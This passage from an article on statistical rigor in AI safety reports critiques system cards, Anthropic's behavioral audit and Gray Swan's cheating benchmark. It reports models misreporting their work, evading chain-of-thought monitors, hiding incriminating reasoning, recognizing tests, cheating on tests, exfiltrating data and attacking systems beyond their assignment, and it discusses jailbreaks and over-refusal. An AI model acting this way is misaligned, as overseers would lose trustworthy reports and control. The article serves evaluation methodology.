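The note under the table could read: "Lower is better. We ran eight metrics on one version of B and show all eight. We did not correct the intervals for the number of metrics, so a result marked 'worse' may be a false alarm. The interval for severe-harm assistance uses Newcombe's method because there were few successes." The developer should add the exact versions of A and B, and the grading model with its instructions.

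B's six bold cells are no longer bold, and the only bold type now marks the two results that count against it. If B had passed the severe-harm guardrail, the table would show "improved" in bold for direct harmful compliance, jailbreaks and prompt injection, as prominently as "worse" for over-refusal.

The sentence that introduces the table should agree with the last column: "We do not claim that B is safer than A. Our test could not rule out an unacceptable rise in severe-harm assistance, and B refused more harmless requests." The developer can add that B complied with fewer harmful requests in this test.

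### Reports with forty metrics

Few readers will study a table with forty rows. The developer can keep the main table for the primary, secondary and guardrail metrics, plus any other metric that got worse, and put the rest in an appendix or a spreadsheet. Dau and colleagues reject lack of space as a reason for leaving results out, because one scatter plot can show any number of them. For A and B, each metric would be a point, with A's failure rate on one axis and B's on the other. The diagonal would separate the metrics that improved from those that got worse. Rare harms would need their own plot or a logarithmic scale, because their points would otherwise crowd into one corner.

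The main table should still give the total number of metrics, for example: "We ran 40 metrics. This table shows 12, and the appendix shows the other 28." *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI safety evaluation, warns against treating companies' safety reports as a complete, unbiased record of results. It recommends that evaluators keep null results and publish a list of their evaluations for each version. The developer can also compare that list with the one from its previous report and give a reason for every metric it has dropped, added, split or merged.

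## Judge a published safety report

Readers would have a dated plan to compare with A and B, but they seldom have one for a real system card. They can still check each claim in the summary by finding the numbers behind it and asking whether those numbers could look the same if the claim were false.

### Do bad results reach the summary?

Recent summaries report bad results fairly openly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Four of its seven opening points, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, report that something got worse. Both models more often left out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Both also resisted jailbreaks less well, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read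 its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

Anthropic also puts bad news near the top of its reports. Its summary for Claude Mythos 5 mentions worse replies to users who discuss suicide and self-harm, and its summary for Mythos 5.1 reports a "slight regression" on overall misaligned behavior. It calls Mythos 5.1's result on automated influence campaigns inconclusive, because the test seems too easy for current models and uses simulated people as targets.

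For Mythos 5, Anthropic adds that new instructions in its own chat app largely dealt with these problems. That helps the app's users, but companies that build their own products on the model write their own instructions, so readers need to know which setup each number describes. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but Fable has extra cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so a jailbreak rate for one may be wrong for the other.

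The GPT-6 Astra card is less consistent in how it uses "significantly". In the overview, OpenAI uses the word for five comparisons with older models, such as "significantly more robust" and "significantly safer", where it seems to mean "a lot". In section 4.2, OpenAI uses the technical sense and describes the worsening on hate as not statistically significant. A reader who misses the switch may think that the five improvements, unlike the worsening, were found to be statistically significant.

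The overview leaves out Astra's worse results on hate, but it does include a more important decline in how well monitors can follow Astra's reasoning. Section 4.1.1 also includes the claim that Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, "across all safety evaluations". In context, this probably refers to one set of text benchmarks, so anyone who quotes it as a summary of the whole card will be wrong.

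OpenAI deserves credit for following some practices the earlier sections recommend. It reports all four versions of HealthBench, a test of health advice, including one that shows no change, although it considers one version more informative than the others. It also explains that it retired two prompt-injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores.

The card also has a dated change log. In September 2026, OpenAI used it to record that it had corrected Astra's HealthBench scores and removed a chart comparing how often models reason about their graders. OpenAI removed the chart to reduce confusion, but keeping the old version beside the explanation would have been better.

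The tests change quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published five weeks after the Astra card, has sections on "Blocker Deception" and "MentalHealthBench". Neither heading appears in the deception and health sections of the Astra card's main text. When OpenAI updated its alignment tests in September, it added Astra's results on the new versions. Readers need results for old and new models on the same tests to tell a change in the model from a change in the test.

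Google DeepMind puts its full results in safety reports and summarizes them in model cards, so readers have to consult both. According to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the company may update a card from time to time, for instance with new evaluations, so anyone who cites one should save a dated copy.

### Tests built from the old model's mistakes

OpenAI built its main text benchmarks around cases its existing models handled badly. For its fixed set of jailbreaks, it told attacker models to break earlier GPT models. These choices make the tests hard, but they also favor any new model with different weaknesses.

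Suppose models A and B each fail on 100 of the same 1,000 requests, with 40 failures in common, so they are equally safe on this set. If the developer builds a test from A's 100 failures, A will fail all of it and B only 40%. Adding more prompts chosen the same way would measure this difference more precisely, but the comparison would still be unfair to A.

OpenAI says it expected the older models to do worse on these jailbreaks for this reason, and that their scores don't represent ordinary use. Its 95% intervals account for random variation in the prompts and answers, but not for how OpenAI chose the prompts. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training. This guards against a different problem, that Astra might have learned to resist only familiar attackers.

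The multi-turn jailbreak test is better evidence because the attackers adapt to each model's answers, so every model faces attacks fitted to its own weaknesses. Astra still did better than earlier models. A developer with only fixed prompts could get a similar check by collecting failures from both models and reporting the two sets separately.

### How many runs would the table need?

One of the card's tables compares how often models accidentally cause harm in simulated workplaces, for example by sending confidential data to the wrong person. It gives percentages without intervals or numbers of runs, but a reader can still work out how many runs each difference would need to reach a p-value of 0.05. The rates below are for models that had OpenAI's policy on when to ask the user for approval, which users get by default.

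| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Runs per model needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 8.0% | 3.0% | 200 |
| Unauthorized transactions | 7.4% | 4.3% | 500 |
| Data exfiltration | 8.8% | 4.5% | 300 |
| Destructive action | 0.0% | 0.0% | No difference to test |
| Service disruption | 1.0% | 0.3% | 1,300 |
| Security weakening | 1.9% | 0.0% | 320 |
| Unauthorized external communication | 8.4% | 1.4% | 100 |
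| Circumventing restrictions | 0.2% | 0.0% | 3,000 |

(The last column assumes independent runs and makes no correction for the number of rows.)

A rounded rate can show the minimum number of runs in a test. One failure in 400 runs is 0.25%, which rounds to 0.3%, so Sol's rate of 0.2% for circumventing restrictions requires more than 400 runs. But OpenAI can't have divided the failures in every row by the same number of runs, because Sol's rate of data exfiltration is higher than its overall rate.

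The main claim, that Astra caused fewer unintended outcomes than Sol, is probably correct. Without the approval policy, the difference is even larger (18.8% for Sol and 3.4% for Astra), and about 50 runs per model would be enough to establish that difference. The claim would be in doubt only if the runs came from a handful of closely related tasks.

OpenAI also writes that giving models the approval policy reduced the rate further, but the evidence for this smaller claim is much weaker. Sol's rate clearly fell, from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and an unpaired comparison would need about 15,000 runs per setup to distinguish that difference from chance. With the policy, Astra's rate of data exfiltration rose from 4.3% to 4.5% and its rate of service disruption rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, but the evidence for these increases is no stronger than the evidence for the decrease.

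### Fewer flags or less visible misbehavior?

OpenAI's overview also reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks (about 53% fewer, according to Section 8.6). Unlike the jailbreak prompts, these tasks resemble work the model will do.

OpenAI judged the models' chains of thought to decide what counted as misaligned. The card also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there, so some of the drop in flags could come from misbehavior that no longer shows up in the chain of thought.

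The number of flags is the amount of misbehavior multiplied by the share the judge detects. If the judge detected 80% of Sol's serious misbehavior, it would have to detect only 38% of Astra's for that to explain the whole drop in flags. A fall in detection that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one would still matter. If the judge detected 60% of Astra's serious misbehavior, the true reduction would be about 37%, not 53%.

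It is therefore still accurate to say that Astra received about half as many flags, but concluding that it misbehaves about half as often would require separate detection rates for the two models. OpenAI could estimate those rates by planting known cases of misbehavior, with and without incriminating reasoning, and counting how many its judge finds.

An outside test also limits the broad claim that Astra is "better aligned" than Sol. In OpenAI's own test of very hard hacking problems, Sol tried to cheat by attacking parts of the test system in 55.4% of the selected cases, and Astra never did. But the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out attacks beyond its assignment more often than Sol in a different set of simulated cyber evaluations. Both results can be right because the situations differ. It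 is still accurate to say that Astra was better aligned on most of OpenAI's tests.

### Anthropic's automated behavioral audit

Anthropic's broadest alignment test is its automated behavioral audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, reports that the audit uses about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and 2,300 sessions for each model tested. In each session, an investigator model sets up a simulated situation and probes the model under test. The investigator can play the user, invent the results of the model's actions, or rewind the conversation and try something else. A separate judge model then scores the session on about 30 dimensions, including safety, honesty and character.

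Anthropic calls Claude Opus 5 "our most aligned model to date", but limits this claim to the audit. It says Opus 5 surpassed Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on a variety of measures.

**Sessions and scenarios.** Each scenario has about two sessions, and sessions that start from the same description often go the same way. Suppose the judge finds some kind of misbehavior in 3% of the old model's sessions and 2% of the new model's. If all 2,300 sessions per model were independent, the p-value would be 0.03. If the two sessions for each scenario had a correlation of 0.5, it would be 0.08.

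**Thirty scores from the same transcripts.** If nothing had changed and the 30 comparisons were independent, there would be a 79% chance of at least one significant difference. If the errors correlate at 0.6, as they may when the scores share transcripts, the chance would be about 42%. The max-T method suits this case, with one coin toss per scenario. Under Holm, the smallest p-value would have to be below about 0.0017 to count as significant.

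In one of its newer cards, Anthropic groups the scores under separate headings for harmful behavior and cooperation with misuse, inappropriate uncooperative behavior, and misleading users. This keeps the trade-off between misuse and needless refusal visible. If Anthropic fixed the groups in advance, it could also test each group first and then look at the dimensions inside it.

A single score for overall misaligned behavior needs only one test, provided that Anthropic chose the score before seeing the results. Anthropic reported the overall result for Mythos 5.1 even though it was unfavorable, which is some evidence that it did. But the claim of a "slight regression" needs an uncertainty interval as much as the claim of "most aligned" does, because the slight worsening may be due to chance.

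An overall score can also miss rare disasters. If it were an average of 2,300 sessions scored from 1 to 10, one session that went from perfectly safe to catastrophic would raise it by only 9/2,300, or about 0.004. A model can also behave better on average and still pose more risk. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released but also wrote that it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk". Anthropic reasoned that a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, even if it misbehaves less often. For example, if misbehavior becomes half as common but three times as damaging, expected harm rises by half.

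To support the words "to date" in its claim about Opus 5, Anthropic would have to show that the model is better aligned than each earlier one. The best score isn't enough, because if four models were equally aligned, the newest would still score best 25% of the time. Anthropic wouldn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, since the claim requires every comparison to succeed. The comparisons should include Mythos Preview, which did slightly better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's tests.

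**Recognizing the test.** Significance tests can't correct for a model acting differently because it thinks it is being tested, a problem that cheema (2026) discusses in the post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An analysis of the models' internal workings found signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, and 32% of Opus 5's, that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. In cheema's view, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed Mythos 5.2's behavior.

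The two percentages roughly limit how much recognizing tests could lower Mythos 5.2's misbehavior score relative to Opus 5's. In the worst case, a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test. Suppose also that both models misbehave equally often when they don't recognize one. Misbehavior can then appear in only 57% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts and 68% of Opus 5's, so Mythos 5.2 would score about 16% lower without behaving any better. A larger difference would need some other explanation. Recognizing tests could also raise the score, because a model that thinks nothing is real may be more willing to misbehave.

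Anthropic could estimate how much awareness of being tested changes the model's behavior by making some scenarios more realistic and comparing the results, or by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested and rerunning the same sessions. Either estimate would be more useful than the share of transcripts with signs of awareness.

Opus 5 scored better in the audit than the three named models on a variety of measures, but the headline doesn't show whether the differences exceed chance, whether they appear on the most serious kinds of misbehavior, or whether they would hold outside of tests. To answer the first two questions, readers would need only a file with one row per session, giving the model, a scenario number and the 30 scores. For two models, the file would have about 4,600 rows, and Anthropic could publish it without revealing any prompts.

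### Gray Swan's cheating rate

Outside evaluators face the same choices. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives each of 20 models a single number, the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

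Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

| Model | Cheating rate | Difference from GPT-6.2 Astra, in whole scenarios |
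|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | None |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 0.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 15.5 |

The last column multiplies each difference by 25. It shows how many scenarios would account for the difference if the other model always cheated in them and GPT-6.2 Astra never did.

For Gemini 3.8 Flash the answer is 15.5, so it must have cheated more often than GPT-6.2 Astra in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios, which is strong evidence of a broad difference. The result for Gemini 4 Neon is less clear, because it may have cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario, or in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23. In the second case, a different choice of scenarios could remove the whole difference. Someone choosing a model would also want to know which pattern occurred, because two predictable weaknesses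 are easier to guard against than occasional cheating everywhere.

NIST's distinction between a fixed benchmark and the wider set of tasks applies here. The benchmark provides only 25 observations for predicting results in other scenarios, however often Gray Swan runs each one, and perhaps fewer if scenarios in the same environment resemble each other. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol are 0.3 points apart, so their order shouldn't influence anyone's choice.

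The average also weights every scenario equally, whether the agent tampers with a test or deletes a colleague's file. A rate for each scenario would let readers apply their own weights. Gray Swan sensibly keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but it could publish the 25 rates with general descriptions of the scenarios.

The press has already read even more into the number. The headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) implies that cheating on small tasks predicts worse conduct when more is at stake. That may be true, but a cheating rate on ordinary tasks can't establish it. Someone would have to test the same models in low-stakes and high-stakes settings and see whether the rankings agree. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.8.

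Cheating also has no single agreed definition. The AI Security Institute counts an action as cheating if it falls outside the scope of the task or if the rules explicitly prohibit it, and uses a language model to find such cases. The institute checked this monitor against cases that people had identified, and presents its rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss some. Gray Swan's rate and the institute's can't go in the same column unless someone has applied both definitions to the same transcripts.

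### "A system card is not a clinical trial"

Developers could reply that this is the wrong standard. A system card records what a company knew when it decided to release a model. The company has only weeks, and it combines the test results with expert attacks, monitoring and judgment. It also has to keep its best prompts secret.

Much of this is right for the release decision itself. OpenAI treats GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it has released to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and it responded with stronger safeguards. A company doesn't need a p-value of 0.05 to justify leaning toward the more cautious classification or to act on a warning sign.

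The reply doesn't cover sentences that compare models. "Significantly more robust", "most aligned to date" and "similar" are all claims about the difference between models, and customers, journalists and regulators will use them to compare models. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6.2 states that both models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Like a tie in a results table, that claim needs intervals that lie within limits set in advance. Mowshowitz adds that if newer models recognize tests more often, equal scores may mean that safety has declined.

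The GPT-6.2 card also shows how a release decision can complicate a comparison. OpenAI changed what the models refuse after seeing worse jailbreak results. That was reasonable, but the earlier scores came from versions of the models that nobody will use. Readers need new results on new prompts for both jailbreaks and over-refusal.

NIST's draft guidance for reports of this kind, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST published it in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. It recommends that evaluators define a test's purpose before choosing benchmarks, report statistical uncertainty, disclose enough detail for others to interpret the results, and limit their claims to what the test supports. The guidance is voluntary, and a company could follow most of it without slowing a release.

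Time and secrecy are weak reasons for leaving out the basics. A company that has run 2,300 sessions can compute an interval in seconds, and publishing the number of runs reveals nothing sensitive. If it doesn't want to do the statistics, it can drop the comparison and write what it did: "We tested the model in these situations, found these failures and added these safeguards." That would support a release decision without claiming that the new model is safer than the old one.
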